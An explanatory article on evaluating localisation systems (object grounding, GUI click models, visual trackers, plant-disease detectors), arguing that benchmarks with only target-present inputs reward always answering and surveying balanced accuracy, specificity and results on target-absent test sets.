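# Why forced-prediction evaluation rewards guessing, and how balanced accuracy and other abstention-aware metrics correct for it

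## Locating a target that may not be there

Localisation is the task of finding where a target is in an input, such as a photograph, a screenshot or a written proof. Given the input and a description of the target, a system returns a location, such as a box around a dog, a point on a button or the number of a faulty step. Researchers measure this skill with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test inputs for which people have already marked the right answers. In many benchmarks every input contains its target, but in real requests the target may be absent.

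Suppose a user tells a program that operates a computer from screenshots to click the Export button, and the screen has no Export button. The program should click nothing. *Scaling Computer-Use Grounding via User Interface Decomposition and Synthesis* (Xie, Deng and colleagues, 2025) includes 54 requests of this kind in OSWorld-G, a benchmark of 564 instructions for desktop screenshots. Its example is an instruction to open the Firefox browser on a screen with no Firefox icon and no other reference to the program. Such requests matter because a program that mistakes Thunderbird, a mail application, for Firefox may bring the computer into a state from which it cannot recover.

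A target can be missing from the screen for ordinary reasons. Xie and colleagues point out that a planning model may have invented the instruction. *T2T Technical Report* (2026), which describes a way of turning video tutorials into training data, mentions menus that had already closed and controls that had scrolled out of view. Sometimes the screen shows a near match. *Do GUI Agents Know When Not to Act?* (2026) describes a request for the red button when every visible button is blue. The agent should stop, and clicking a blue button is an error.

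An input is *target-present* if it contains the target and *target-absent* if it doesn't. An evaluation uses *forced prediction* if the system must return a location or can gain nothing by withholding one. Sometimes the task definition itself forces a prediction. *SafeGround* (2026), a paper on how far to trust models that locate targets on a screen, defines such a model as a function that assigns a coordinate to every pair of screenshot and instruction, so the model cannot answer that the target is absent. Other evaluations allow an empty answer and include both kinds of input. Balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on the two kinds, is one way to score them.

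### When a location counts as correct

For boxes the usual measure is intersection over union (IoU). It divides the area that the returned box A shares with the annotated box B by the area that the two cover together:

IoU = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Identical boxes have an IoU of 1, and boxes that do not overlap have an IoU of 0. The organisers of PASCAL VOC, an object-recognition competition that began in 2005, set the threshold for a correct box at 0.5. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes a much larger competition that kept this threshold, except for small objects when the task was to find every object in an image.

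Their reason is easy to check. Take an object of 10 × 10 pixels and a returned box of 20 × 20 pixels that contains all of it. The shared area is 100 pixels and the joint area is 400, so the IoU is 0.25 and the box fails. Yet it is off by only about 5 pixels in each direction, which is the average error of the human annotators themselves. Russakovsky and colleagues therefore lowered the threshold for an object of width w and height h to

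min(0.5, wh / ((w + 10)(h + 10)))

which comes to exactly 0.25 in the example and lets the box pass. The change matters only for objects smaller than about 25 × 25 pixels, 5.5% of the objects in their validation set for that task.

A stricter rule is better when cutting off part of the target does harm, as when selecting a stretch of text. The box rule in *PointerBench* (2026), a benchmark of fine-grained screen targets, requires the returned box to cover at least 90% of the annotated box, and at least 70% of the returned box to lie within the annotated one. A box that covers exactly half of the target and nothing else has an IoU of 0.5, which is the PASCAL VOC threshold, but it fails this rule because it covers far less than 90% of the target.

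Scoring a click is simpler because a click is a single point. It is correct if it falls inside the annotated box. Xie and colleagues score OSWorld-G this way, as do most benchmarks for *GUI grounding*, the task of turning an instruction into a position on a graphical user interface.

The point rule marks some correct clicks as wrong, because interfaces often offer the same action in several places. A product's picture and its title both open the product page, and clicking a checkbox's label ticks the box. Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Right Click, Wrong Box*, measured how often this happens by executing three models' clicks on two live web applications and comparing the result with that of a click on the annotated target. Of the clicks that missed the box, about one in five on a code-hosting site and about one in three on an online shop did exactly what the instruction called for.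 Clicks can't be executed on ScreenSpot-v2, a standard benchmark of still screenshots, so human judges estimated the share there, putting it at 6.4% overall and 14.4% for web pages.

Correcting for this would raise ScreenSpot-v2 scores by an estimated 0.2 to 1.8 percentage points, which is similar in size to the gaps researchers report between models on that benchmark. Across 29 recent papers, Yuan and colleagues found a median difference of 1.15 points between a new model and the best earlier model of its size. The point rule can therefore distinguish a strong system from a weak one, but it is too coarse to rank two strong systems a point apart. The flaw affects only target-present inputs, since a target-absent input has no box to miss.

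When the target is a faulty step in an argument, the location is a step number, and answers are commonly scored by exact match. If the annotators marked step 4 as the first error, an answer of 4 is correct and an answer of 5 is wrong. The answer format also needs an agreed way to indicate that no step is faulty, because a flawless argument is a target-absent input.

### Five outcomes and three rates

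Once a rule defines which responses are correct, each response falls into one of five classes. The table gives invented counts for a system tested on 100 inputs with a target and 100 without.

| Input | Response | Outcome | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target present | Right location | Present and rightly located | 70 |
| Target present | Wrong location | Present and wrongly located | 18 |
| Target present | No location | Present and missed | 12 |
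| Target absent | Some location | Absent and answered | 35 |
| Target absent | No location | Absent and left unanswered | 65 |

The *located true positive rate* (located TPR) is the share of target-present inputs for which the system returns the correct location, here 70/100, or 0.70. The *false positive rate* (FPR) is the share of target-absent inputs for which the system returns any location, here 35/100, or 0.35. *Specificity*, also called the true negative rate, is 1 minus the FPR, or 0.65.

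The true positive rate here counts only targets that the system located correctly. The system in the table returned a location on 88 of the 100 target-present inputs, so a test that checked only whether it reported a target would give it a true positive rate of 0.88. Because 18 of those locations were wrong, its rate is 0.70 when the location must be correct. *Detection* means deciding whether a target is present and *localisation* means saying where it is, and a system can be good at one but poor at the other.

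Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2017), in *Discriminative Bimodal Networks for Visual Localization and Detection with Natural Language Queries*, explain why a model that is good at locating objects may be bad at deciding whether they are present. To locate an object in a single image, a model can score every candidate region and pick the highest, so the scores need to be right only relative to each other. To decide whether the object is there at all, the model must compare its best score with a threshold, and the threshold works only if scores from different images and descriptions are on a common scale.

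*Prevalence* is the share of target-present inputs, in a test set or in use. It is 0.5 in the table and about 0.90 in OSWorld-G, where 510 of 564 requests are feasible. Each of the three rates is calculated over only target-present or only target-absent inputs. Adding target-absent inputs of the same difficulty therefore lowers prevalence but does not change the rates, provided the system's behaviour stays the same.

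How far a user can trust a given response changes with the prevalence of missing targets. *Learning GUI Grounding with Spatial Reasoning from Visual Feedback* (2025) tested detection on its own. Its model, GUI-Cursor, first zooms in on part of the screen, and in about 10.3% of cases the zoomed view cuts the target off. When prompted only to judge whether the target was in view, the model detected 31% of the missing targets and wrongly labeled 20% of the present ones missing. At those rates, 1,000 views would include about 103 missing targets, of which the model would detect 32, and 897 present ones, of which it would label 179 missing. Only about 15% of its "missing" labels would be correct. The paper concluded that acting on these labels would lower overall accuracy.

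### Where the vocabulary comes from

Most of these terms come from *signal detection theory*, a mathematical account of decisions based on noisy evidence. The psychologist John Swets borrowed the idea from radar experts of the Second World War, according to *John Swets*, an award citation from the Association for Psychological Science. A radar operator has to decide whether a flicker on the display is an aircraft or noise, and can either miss a real aircraft or report one that isn't there. The modern theory took shape in the early 1950s (Wixted, 2026, *Signal Detection Theory*).

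Wixted illustrates the terms with a memory test in which a person studies 25 faces, then sees them mixed with 25 new ones and must call each face old or new. In his example, the person recognises 21 of the old faces (hits) and fails to recognise 4 (misses), and calls 4 of the new faces old (false alarms) and 21 new (correct rejections). Because there are 25 faces of each kind, the hit rate and false alarm rate determine all four counts. Localisation adds a fifth outcome, because a "yes" can point to the wrong place. Describing all five outcomes takes three independent numbers, so two rates are not enough.

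The terms "target-present" and "target-absent" come from visual-search experiments, in which people look for one item among distractors. *Analyzing Response Times and Other Types of Time-to-Event Data* describes a typical one, in which ten participants looked for a red vertical rectangle among green vertical and red horizontal ones, in displays of 3 to 18 items. The target was present on half of the trials, and participants pressed one key if it was there and another if it was not. They didn't have to indicate where it was, so the experiment measured only detection.

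People take longer to establish that a target is absent than that it is present, because they can stop looking once they find it but have to inspect more of the display to rule it out. In human data that *Do vision-language models search like humans?* (Wick, 2026) uses as a benchmark, each extra item in a hard display added 9.2 milliseconds to the response time when the target was present and 25.7 milliseconds when it was absent.

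Laboratory search displays usually contain the target half of the time, but targets appear in well below 1% of cancer screenings and airport baggage checks (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026, *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*). When experimenters make targets rare, the share that people miss rises from about 10% to 30 or 40%, mostly because people demand more evidence before they report a target. Prevalence therefore affects how people respond, even though it does not appear in the formulas for the rates.

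The meaning of "positive" differs between papers. The FPR defined above counts only target-absent inputs, but in the ImageNet task of finding every object, a box in the wrong place is a false positive even when the image contains the object. In the GUI-Cursor test, a positive is a missing target, so the "false-positive rate" of 20% is the share of present targets that the model called missing.

### Two meanings of returning nothing

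Returning no location is *abstention*, and it can mean "the target is not here" or "I cannot tell".

*LookAgain* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that locates targets on a screen and can explicitly report that a target is absent. The model proposes a location, receives an enlarged view of that spot with a marker on it, and then either proposes another location or ends the search. It ends with the status "success", which commits it to its last proposal, or "failed", which marks the instruction as infeasible on that screenshot. The training reward counts an answer as correct when the target is present only if the model ends with "success" and the centre of its last box lies inside the annotated box, and when the target is absent only if the model ends with "failed".

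The human judges in the ScreenSpot-v2 audit are a good example of answering "I cannot tell". They had to decide from a still image whether a click outside the box would have done the same thing as a click inside it. For 17 of 360 clicks, the image showed too little to decide, so the judges put these in a separate category. Yuan and colleagues excluded them from the 6.4% figure and also reported a range, from 6.1% if none of the 17 clicks would have worked to 10.8% if all of them would have.

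*The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026), a benchmark of when robots should decline an instruction, also lists a missing object and an ambiguous one as separate reasons to abstain. A robot told to fetch "the mug" from a table without mugs faces a target-absent input. If there are two mugs on the table, the target is probably there, but the robot lacks the information to pick it out.

The five-outcome table does not distinguish an empty answer that means the Export button is absent from one that means the system could not find it. On a target-present input, both count as misses, although only the first is false. On a target-absent input, both count towards specificity, although the second does not show that the system could tell the button was absent. Separating them requires an output format with two different signals, or a confidence value next to each answer. The usual coordinate-based screen models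 provide neither. *SafeGround* points out that they return a point with no estimate of how uncertain it is.

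## Why a score on target-present inputs alone rewards always answering

On many localisation benchmarks, a system loses nothing by always returning a location. The argument that this encourages guessing has three premises:

1. Every test input contains the target.
2. A wrong location scores the same as no location, namely zero.
3. Developers choose or train systems by the score.

The first two are facts about a benchmark, and together they make always answering the best policy under its score. The third connects the score to how real systems behave, and it needs separate evidence.

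### Answering never scores less than silence

Let q be the probability that a system names the right place on a given input. If it answers, it earns 1 with probability q and 0 otherwise, so its expected score is

q × 1 + (1 − q) × 0 = q

If the model answers, its expected score is q, the probability that the location it returns is correct. If it abstains, it scores 0. Answering is therefore never worse on average, and it is better whenever q is above zero, however small q is. Answering also can't lower the score on any single input, because a returned location scores 0 or 1 and an empty answer scores 0.

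Suppose an argument has ten steps, exactly one of them faulty, and a system cannot tell which. Choosing at random gives q = 0.1. On 100 such arguments, the system would name the faulty step about 10 times, compared with none if it always abstained. It would also flag about 90 sound steps as faulty, but this would not lower its score.

Now suppose a better system can find the error in 60 of the 100 arguments but not in the other 40. If it answers only when it has found the error, it scores 60%. If it guesses at random on the rest, it scores about 64% and names about 36 sound steps as faulty. The score table shows the four-point improvement but not these wrong answers.

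Blind guessing gains less when there are more places to choose from. A random click on a 1920 × 1080 pixel screen lands inside a 100 × 40 pixel button about once in 500 tries. But an uncertain system rarely guesses blindly. If it has narrowed the search to two similar icons, q is about 0.5, and clicking one earns about half a point on average.

The proof fails if wrong locations cost points, because silence then beats a sufficiently doubtful answer. (The same reasoning applies to question-answering tests that give no credit for "I don't know".) It also fails if some inputs lack the target and an empty answer earns full credit on them. Let p be the probability that the target is present, and q the chance of naming the right place if it is. Answering then earns pq and silence earns 1 − p, so answering pays only when

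q > (1 − p) / p

A few target-absent inputs therefore change the incentive very little. Under plain accuracy on OSWorld-G, a model that cannot tell feasible requests from infeasible ones scores highest by clicking whenever its chance of a hit is above 54/510, or about 11%. *MOSEv2* (2025), a dataset for outlining a chosen object throughout a video, describes the same effect. In videos where the object rarely disappears, a model that always draws an outline may benefit, because its mistakes on the empty frames have little effect on its score.

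When most inputs lack the target, the incentive reverses and favors never answering. In *When Predicting Nothing Beats SAM 3*, Hong, Park and colleagues (2026) collected videos in which the object is visible in only about 20% or 40% of frames. The usual score for outlining objects in video gives full marks for outlining nothing when the object is absent. On the 20% videos, a program that never outlines anything scored 80.0, while SAM 3, a strong segmentation model, scored 78.7. On the 40% videos, the program scored 59.9 and SAM 3 scored 84.4.

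### Standard box and click scores

In *referring expression comprehension*, a system receives a photograph and a phrase such as "a cat standing on the wash basin" and returns a box. The standard datasets include RefCOCO and its variants. In *Towards Understanding Visual Grounding in Vision-Language Models*, Pantazopoulos and Özyiğit (2025) point out that the task assumes the phrase describes exactly one object in the image, which is often untrue in practice. Newer, generalised versions also include phrases that match several objects or none.

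The usual score is top-1 accuracy, the share of inputs on which the system's single best box is correct. A wrong box and a missing box both count as zero. Li, Wang and colleagues observed in *Iterative Robust Visual Grounding with Masked Reference based Centerpoint Supervision* that existing methods assumed the object was present and returned boxes even for descriptions that did not fit the image.

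In click benchmarks, too, a click one pixel outside the button gets the same score as a click in another window or no click at all. ScreenSpot-Pro, a benchmark of 1,581 tasks in professional software, scores clicks this way and has no requests that a model should refuse.

In *UI-Venus-1.5 Technical Report* (2026), Ant Group's Venus Team trained a screen model to return the coordinates [-1, -1] when the requested element is missing. The team accepted that this may slightly lower scores on benchmarks without such cases, such as ScreenSpot-Pro, but did not report the size of the effect. A lower score would be consistent with the proof, since a refusal on a target-present input can lose a point but never gain one.

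A model can in principle avoid this loss by refusing only when the target is missing. UI-Venus-1.5 still had the best ScreenSpot-Pro score in the team's comparison, at 69.6%. Zhang and colleagues likewise found that LookAgain improved on both ordinary requests and requests that called for refusal. They also found that many strong screen models did well on ordinary requests but almost always failed to refuse when they should have. A test set without target-absent inputs would not have revealed this difference.

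The box rule is also used in training. According to Yuan and colleagues, the standard way to train screen models by reinforcement learning is to reward points inside the box and use an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). In GRPO, the model makes several attempts at the same input. The algorithm subtracts the group's mean reward from each attempt's reward and divides the difference by the group's standard deviation. It then makes attempts with a positive result more likely and those with a negative result less likely.

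Suppose that one of eight attempts hits the box, six miss it and one is empty. The mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33. The hit receives a normalized reward of about +2.6, while the misses and the empty answer each receive about −0.4. If all eight attempts fail, their rewards are equal and no attempt receives a signal. So this reward never makes an empty answer more likely on target-present inputs. Many recipes, including the Venus Team's, add a reward for a correctly formatted answer. If the format cannot express absence, an empty answer loses that reward too.

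### What happened in visual tracking

It is harder to establish whether such incentives shape real systems. The best historical case is visual tracking, in which a program receives a box around an object in one frame of a video and must find the object in later frames. *Long-term Tracking in the Wild* (Valmadre, Bertinetto and colleagues, 2018) compared eight earlier benchmarks and found that none labelled the object absent in any frame. When something hid the object completely, the annotators of one benchmark, OTB-100, put the box on whatever was in front of it. Another, UAV123, left such frames out of the score. Most trackers of the time returned a box in every frame, which Valmadre and colleagues attributed to these benchmarks' influence.

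They built a new benchmark, OxUvA, in which objects do disappear. It has 366 object tracks from 337 YouTube videos, averaging 2.4 minutes each, with one labelled frame per second. To keep the task from being trivial, the researchers discarded any track on which a stationary box would have been correct in at least half of the frames. In 52% of the tracks, the object is absent from at least one labelled frame.

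Only 4% of all labels are "absent", so a tracker could reach high accuracy without ever reporting an absence. The study therefore reported the located true positive rate and the specificity separately. It counted a box as correct if its intersection over union was at least 0.5.

Valmadre and colleagues tested ten trackers. Among recent methods with public code, they could find only two that reported absence, TLD and LCT. They made a third, SiamFC+R, by adding a simple rule to SiamFC. When its best match score falls below a threshold, SiamFC+R reports the object absent and searches random parts of the frame until the score recovers. *High-Performance Long-Term Tracking with Meta-Updater* (2020), which introduced a later tracker, LTMU, gives the exact results. The table orders the ten trackers by located TPR, as a benchmark without absent labels would rank them.

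| Tracker | Reports absence | Located TPR | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| MDNet | No | 0.472 | 0 |
| SiamFC+R | Yes | 0.427 | 0.481 |
| SINT | No | 0.426 | 0 |
| ECO-HC | No | 0.395 | 0 |
| SiamFC | No | 0.391 | 0 |
| EBT | No | 0.321 | 0 |
| BACF | No | 0.316 | 0 |
| LCT | Yes | 0.292 | 0.537 |
| Staple | No | 0.273 | 0 |
| TLD | Yes | 0.208 | 0.895 |

Seven of the ten trackers never reported an absence. MDNet comes first in this order and TLD last, although TLD recognised almost 90% of the absences. The study's own ranking, which used a geometric mean of the two rates, put TLD second and MDNet fourth.

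These results fit the incentive argument but don't prove it. Researchers defined "short-term tracking" as a task in which the program doesn't have to find an object again after losing it, and both the benchmarks and the trackers may simply have followed that definition. Nobody trained the same trackers under two scoring rules and compared the results.

Another result does suggest that the trackers failed to report absence more because the evaluation didn't reward it than because they couldn't detect it. Many trackers compute an internal score for how well the best match fits. When Valmadre and colleagues replaced low-scoring boxes with "absent" reports, they got much better combinations of the two rates than when they replaced random boxes. The internal scores therefore contained information about absence that was missing from the trackers' output.

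SiamFC+R reported absences, yet it also located the object in 42.7% of target-present frames, against 39.1% for SiamFC, so even a benchmark without absent labels would have favoured it. This is probably because its wider search recovers lost objects. The result doesn't contradict the proof, which compares answering with abstaining on one input while ability stays fixed. SiamFC+R could have run the same search and still returned a box in every frame.

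Later trackers fit the incentive argument. By 2020, several test sets included disappearing objects, and the LTMU paper added four newer trackers to the OxUvA comparison. All four reported absences, with specificities from 0.485 to 0.776. LTMU itself reached a located TPR of 0.749 and a specificity of 0.754. But this is weak evidence about the field, because a paper on long-term tracking will naturally compare trackers suited to long videos.

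Long-term tracking benchmarks still differ in how much they test whether a tracker can recognize that an object is absent. VOTS, an annual challenge, requires trackers to report "not present" for an absent object. Kristan, Matas and colleagues, in *The Second Visual Object Tracking Segmentation VOTS2024 Challenge Results*, found that the winner correctly reported absence in 78% of cases. Kristan, Matas and colleagues (2025), in *The Third Visual Object Tracking Segmentation VOTS2025 Challenge Results*, kept the same combined setup for short and long videos. Researchers also still use LaSOT, where the object is visible in 97% of frames by Hong and colleagues' count. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *PARMA*, report their main results on LaSOT for a tracker that can return an empty prediction, but LaSOT has too few frames without the object to test that ability well.

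### When the user already knows that the target is there

The strongest objection is that a score on target-present inputs is a valid measure of how often the system finds the target when it is there. In *failure attribution*, for example, an engineer knows that an automated run failed and wants to know which step broke it. Testing the system on successful runs would measure an ability that the engineer doesn't need.

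This objection is sound if something other than the system has established that the target is present, and if a wrong location would harm the user no more than an empty answer. For example, an engineer who quickly checks every suggestion may find even a guess with a one-in-ten chance of being right a useful place to start.

The first condition holds less often than it may seem. A run can fail because the task was impossible or an outside service was down, and then there may be no faulty step to find. The second condition fails when a false lead wastes a lot of time. If the target is known to be present, "the target is not here" is a wrong answer, but "I cannot tell" can still save the engineer hours of looking in the wrong place.

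The objection also fails when someone uses the conditional score to choose a system for inputs that may lack the target. Suppose system A finds 80% of targets and always answers, while system B finds 76% and correctly returns nothing on 70% of target-absent inputs. A scores four points higher on target-present inputs. If a fraction π of inputs contain the target, A is correct on 0.80π of all inputs and B on 0.76π + 0.70(1 − π). A is correct more often only if π is above about 0.946. At π = 0.9, A is correct on 72.0% of inputs and B on 75.4%.

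### Changing the prompt instead of the score

Another objection is that forced prediction comes from the instructions, so a better prompt can fix it without a new metric. *MEGA-GUI* (2025), which divides the work of locating screen elements among several models, is good evidence for this. Before looking for a location, it uses Gemini 2.5 Pro to check whether the instruction can be carried out on the screen.

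In earlier reported results, Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly refused 38.9% of the 54 infeasible requests in OSWorld-G without this separate check. With the check, it refused between 68.5% and 78.0%, depending on the wording and on whether the screenshot was enlarged. It also wrongly rejected between 3.3% and 9.9% of the 510 feasible requests. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of wording, since the check also splits the task in two, but the results show that the model could recognise many missing targets without retraining.

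Developers still need a score to choose the prompt. On the 510 feasible requests alone, the check can only lower that score, because it wrongly rejects between 17 and 50 of them and there are no infeasible requests for it to catch. Anyone tuning the system on those requests would therefore remove it. *MEGA-GUI* measured errors on both kinds of request, so it could weigh wrong rejections against missed infeasible requests. To avoid frustrating users, it chose the version with the fewest wrong rejections, which refused 68.5% of the infeasible requests, over the one that refused 78.0%.

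The check also makes the conditional score more appropriate for the locating model that follows it. The chosen version passes about 493 feasible and 17 infeasible requests, so only about 3% of the requests that reach the locating model lack a target, compared with nearly 10% before the check. But measuring how well the check itself works still requires target-absent inputs.

A prompt can also encourage guessing. In *T2T Technical Report*, the first prompt for locating a screen element lets the model answer that the target is not present, but instructs it to prefer a best guess if there is any plausible match. This is reasonable when a more cautious second pass can reject the target and a separate model checks uncertain locations. Without those later checks, the prompt would encourage a click on every near match.

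## What systems do when the object, button or event is absent

When researchers add target-absent inputs to a test, many systems return a location for nearly all of them, even when the instructions allow an empty answer. How often this happens depends heavily on how closely the missing target resembles something present. Papers use the terms rejection accuracy, refusal accuracy and no-target accuracy for the share of target-absent inputs to which a system gives an empty answer, which is the specificity defined earlier.

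### Descriptions with one wrong detail

*GroundingME* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested 25 models that accept both images and text. Its benchmark has 1,005 samples, each pairing a detailed photograph with a description. In 804 samples the description fits exactly one object. In the other 201 it fits nothing, because the annotators inserted or kept an error about the object's appearance, parts, text or state. One description is of a light-haired child in a long-sleeved white shirt and black trousers, but the photograph shows a light-haired child in a short-sleeved white shirt and blue shorts.

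The prompt included instructions to make sure every detail was accurate and to return a null value if no object matched. Even so, 16 of the 25 models scored 0.0% on the 201 target-absent samples. The best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, correctly rejected 14 (7.0%). Qwen3-VL-235B had the highest score on the whole benchmark, 45.1%, but rejected none of the target-absent samples. Larger models did no better within the Qwen3-VL family, where all six models, from 2 billion to 235 billion parameters, scored zero on these samples.

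Faulty labels don't explain these results. Li and colleagues gave people 100 samples and asked only whether to reject the description. The target was absent from 51 of the samples. The participants answered 91 correctly.

The models in this test answered without reasoning first. When Li and colleagues switched reasoning on for seven of them, specificity rose to between 1.5% and 9.5%. In one attempt at the child example, Qwen3-VL-235B listed the mismatches in its reasoning and returned null. In another, it listed the same mismatches but wrote that the description might contain an error, and returned a box around the child.

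The second answer is an error here because the prompt required every detail to match. In ordinary conversation it might be the helpful one, since people misremember what others were wearing. A test built from near matches therefore partly measures how strictly a model interprets a description, and its result means little unless the instructions specify how strict to be.

The model could also refuse correctly more often than its usual score suggests. Li and colleagues sampled 16 answers per input and had DeepSeek-R1, a language model that could not see the image, pick the one with the best reasoning. This raised specificity from an average of 5.7% to 15.4%.

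### Phrases that fit nothing in the photograph

gRefCOCO, a generalised version of RefCOCO, has a larger set of target-absent inputs. Ding, Liu and colleagues (2026) report in *GREx* that 34,537 of its 259,859 phrases match nothing in the picture. Without further rules, annotators kept writing phrases such as "dog" for pictures that had no dog. The researchers therefore required each phrase to have some connection to the picture. If a picture showed children but none in blue, annotators could write "the kid in blue" but not "airplane". Annotators who could not think of a suitable phrase could borrow a misleading one from another image. A second person, who saw only the image and the phrase, then had to confirm that nothing matched.

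Ding and colleagues pair no-target accuracy with *target accuracy*, the share of target-present inputs on which a system returns anything. Target accuracy measures only detection, so it can't replace the located TPR.

*VIRO* (Park, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) measured located TPR on ordinary RefCOCO phrases and specificity on the no-target phrases of gRefCOCO. The table shows part of the comparison, for test images in which the ordinary phrases refer to people.

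| System | Located TPR (%) | Specificity (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B, prompt silent about absence | 94.7 | 3.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B, told to return an empty list if there is no object | 91.7 | 47.3 |
| UNINEXT, trained with no-target phrases | 91.5 | 49.3 |
| VIRO | 71.9 | 50.2 |
| ViperGPT | 66.7 | 0.2 |
| SS-CLIP | 66.5 | 0.0 |
| NAVER | 64.2 | 3.4 |
| HYDRA | 62.8 | 7.5 |
| GroundingDINO-T | 57.2 | 22.8 |
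| NAVER with its retries switched off | 54.8 | 71.6 |

Adding one sentence to the prompt that allowed Qwen2.5-VL-72B to return nothing raised its specificity by 44 points and lowered its located TPR by 3 points. The model could already detect many of the absences, but the original prompt did not lead it to report them. Allowing an empty answer is not always enough, however. The GroundingME prompt also allowed one, and Qwen2.5-VL-72B rejected only 3.0% of the target-absent samples.

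Several of the lowest figures reflect how the systems work more than what they can recognise. SS-CLIP picks the best of a set of ready-made boxes, so it always returns one. ViperGPT's instructions make it return the whole image when it finds no object, which did not count as an abstention because Park and colleagues counted only empty results. When a search fails, NAVER tries again up to five times, lowering the detection threshold if necessary.

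When Park and colleagues switched off NAVER's retries, its specificity rose from 3.4% to 71.6% and its located TPR fell from 64.2% to 54.8%. The average of the two rates was then 63.2%, slightly above VIRO's 61.1%. VIRO's large lead over the standard NAVER therefore comes mostly from NAVER's retries, which are designed to keep it looking until it finds something, although VIRO also locates many more of the targets that are present.

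VIRO uses a language model to turn a phrase such as "an elephant to the left of a man" into a short program, and each step of the program can end the search. The program first looks for elephants. An object detector proposes boxes, and CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a text, compares each box with the word "elephant" and with a list of common categories. If no box passes this check, the program returns nothing. If some do, a later step checks whether any elephant is to the left of a man.

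Park and colleagues added these parts one at a time. The detector alone had a specificity of 22.8%. Splitting the phrase into steps raised it to 38.9%, checking the spatial relations to 39.3%, and the CLIP check to 50.2%. The CLIP check also lowered the located TPR from 74.6% to 71.9%, because it removed some correct boxes. Even the complete system returns a box for about half of the phrases that match nothing.

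### A tractor in a picture of a dog

An *open-vocabulary detector* draws boxes around objects of any class the user names. *Fantastic Tractor-Dogs and How Not to Find Them with Open-Vocabulary Detectors* (Ruis, Burghouts and Kuijf, 2026) gives the example of Grounding DINO, which confidently labels a golden retriever a tractor when the prompt asks for a tractor. The standard benchmarks COCO and LVIS rarely reveal this error because nearly every image in them contains at least one class the detector has to find.

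LVIS does, however, list some classes that annotators have confirmed to be absent from each image. Ruis and colleagues prompted the detectors with one class at a time and counted the boxes that they returned for the absent ones. At a common confidence threshold, one version of LLMDet returned an average of 2.4 false boxes per absent class. (This figure can exceed 1, unlike the FPR, because a detector can return several boxes for one prompt.)

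They then raised each detector's threshold until it returned only 0.05 false boxes per absent class, and measured how well it still found the objects that were there. They used average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a detector finds more of the objects and gives correct boxes higher confidence than wrong ones. On the ordinary benchmark, LLMDet scored 0.466 and OV-DINO, which has a different design, scored 0.349. With the raised thresholds, LLMDet fell to 0.125 and OV-DINO only to 0.316, more than twice LLMDet's score.

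Ruis and colleagues trace the problem to detectors that mix information from the prompt into the image features early on. They do this with *attention*, which distributes a fixed amount of weight over the words in the prompt. If "tractor" is the only word, every part of the image has to take in some information about tractors, including the part that shows the dog. Adding a class that is in the image, such as "grass", to the prompt usually removes the error.

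To fix this, they add neutral tokens to the prompt as extra classes and discard any box the detector assigns to those classes. Attention can then go to these tokens instead. This raised LLMDet's average precision at 0.05 false boxes per absent class from 0.125 to 0.349 without retraining.

Before the remedy, prompts naming an absent class produced about 2.3 false boxes per image, whether the class was common or rare. After it, the few remaining errors were mostly near matches, such as a Labrador labelled as a cocker spaniel or a plain pumpkin labelled as a jack-o'-lantern. A system can therefore reject an unrelated object easily only if it has some way of choosing "none of these".

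### Healthy plants and wrong diseases

*AgroGround* (Alshehhi, Han and Anwer, 2026) separates two kinds of absence. Its benchmark has 1,478 photographs, of which 973 show a known disease, pest or other target and 505 show healthy plants. In the first kind, a model is asked to find a disease on a healthy plant, so there is nothing to mark. In the second, it is asked to find a target that is absent from one of the other 973 photographs, which shows a different target.

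To succeed on the second kind, a model has to recognise what it sees. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-2B on a mixture containing 12% healthy-plant queries. The model then returned nothing for 94.1% of healthy plants but only 28.6% of queries that named the wrong disease, averaged over three training runs. It had learned to tell sick plants from healthy ones much better than to tell one disease from another.

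*Pair accuracy* is the share of the 973 photographs on which the model both locates the true target and returns nothing for the wrong name. A model that always answers scores zero, as does one that never answers. The fine-tuned model scored 18.1%.

A model may reject a wrong name less often when the name is plausible. For 496 photographs, Alshehhi and colleagues could choose a wrong name from the same crop, and they also tried a random name from outside that crop. One of the fine-tuned models rejected 25.4% of the same-crop names and 36.7% of the random ones. The images, model and wording were the same, so the difference comes from the choice of name.

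Differences between test sets can be far larger. Qwen3-VL-8B, without any fine-tuning, appears in both the GroundingME and the AgroGround experiments, on six sets of target-absent inputs:

| Target-absent inputs | Number | Correctly left empty (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptions with a subtle error (GroundingME) | 201 | 0.0 |
| Wrong target names (AgroGround) | 973 | 15.5 |
| Altered object descriptions (RefCOCOg) | 11,490 | 30.5 |
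| Healthy plants (AgroGround) | 505 | 30.9 |
| Healthy plants (PlantDoc) | 555 | 51.5 |
| Farm targets of a different family (AgroVG) | 199 | 88.9 |

The prompts and images also differ between these sets, so the kind of absence explains only part of the spread. Still, testing this model only on AgroVG would suggest that it usually recognises a missing target, while testing it only on GroundingME would suggest that it never does. A specificity figure is therefore hard to interpret without a description of the target-absent inputs used to measure it.

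### Newer models

The GroundingME results are for models from 2025. In November 2026, Alshehhi and colleagues tested five newer commercial models and the open model Qwen3-VL-235B on AgroGround. The table's F1 column shows how well each model located true targets, on a scale from 0 to 1. F1 is high only if the model finds most of the annotated boxes and most of the boxes it returns are right. The other columns give the percentage of queries for which the model returned nothing, which is correct in the first two columns and an error in the last.

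| Model | F1 | Healthy plant | Wrong name | True name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.597 | 89.1 | 67.8 | 4.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.561 | 92.7 | 75.1 | 7.2 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.531 | 39.0 | 23.5 | 0.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.520 | 43.4 | 26.5 | 1.2 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0.499 | 92.5 | 77.4 | 10.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 0.411 | 56.4 | 25.8 | 1.4 |

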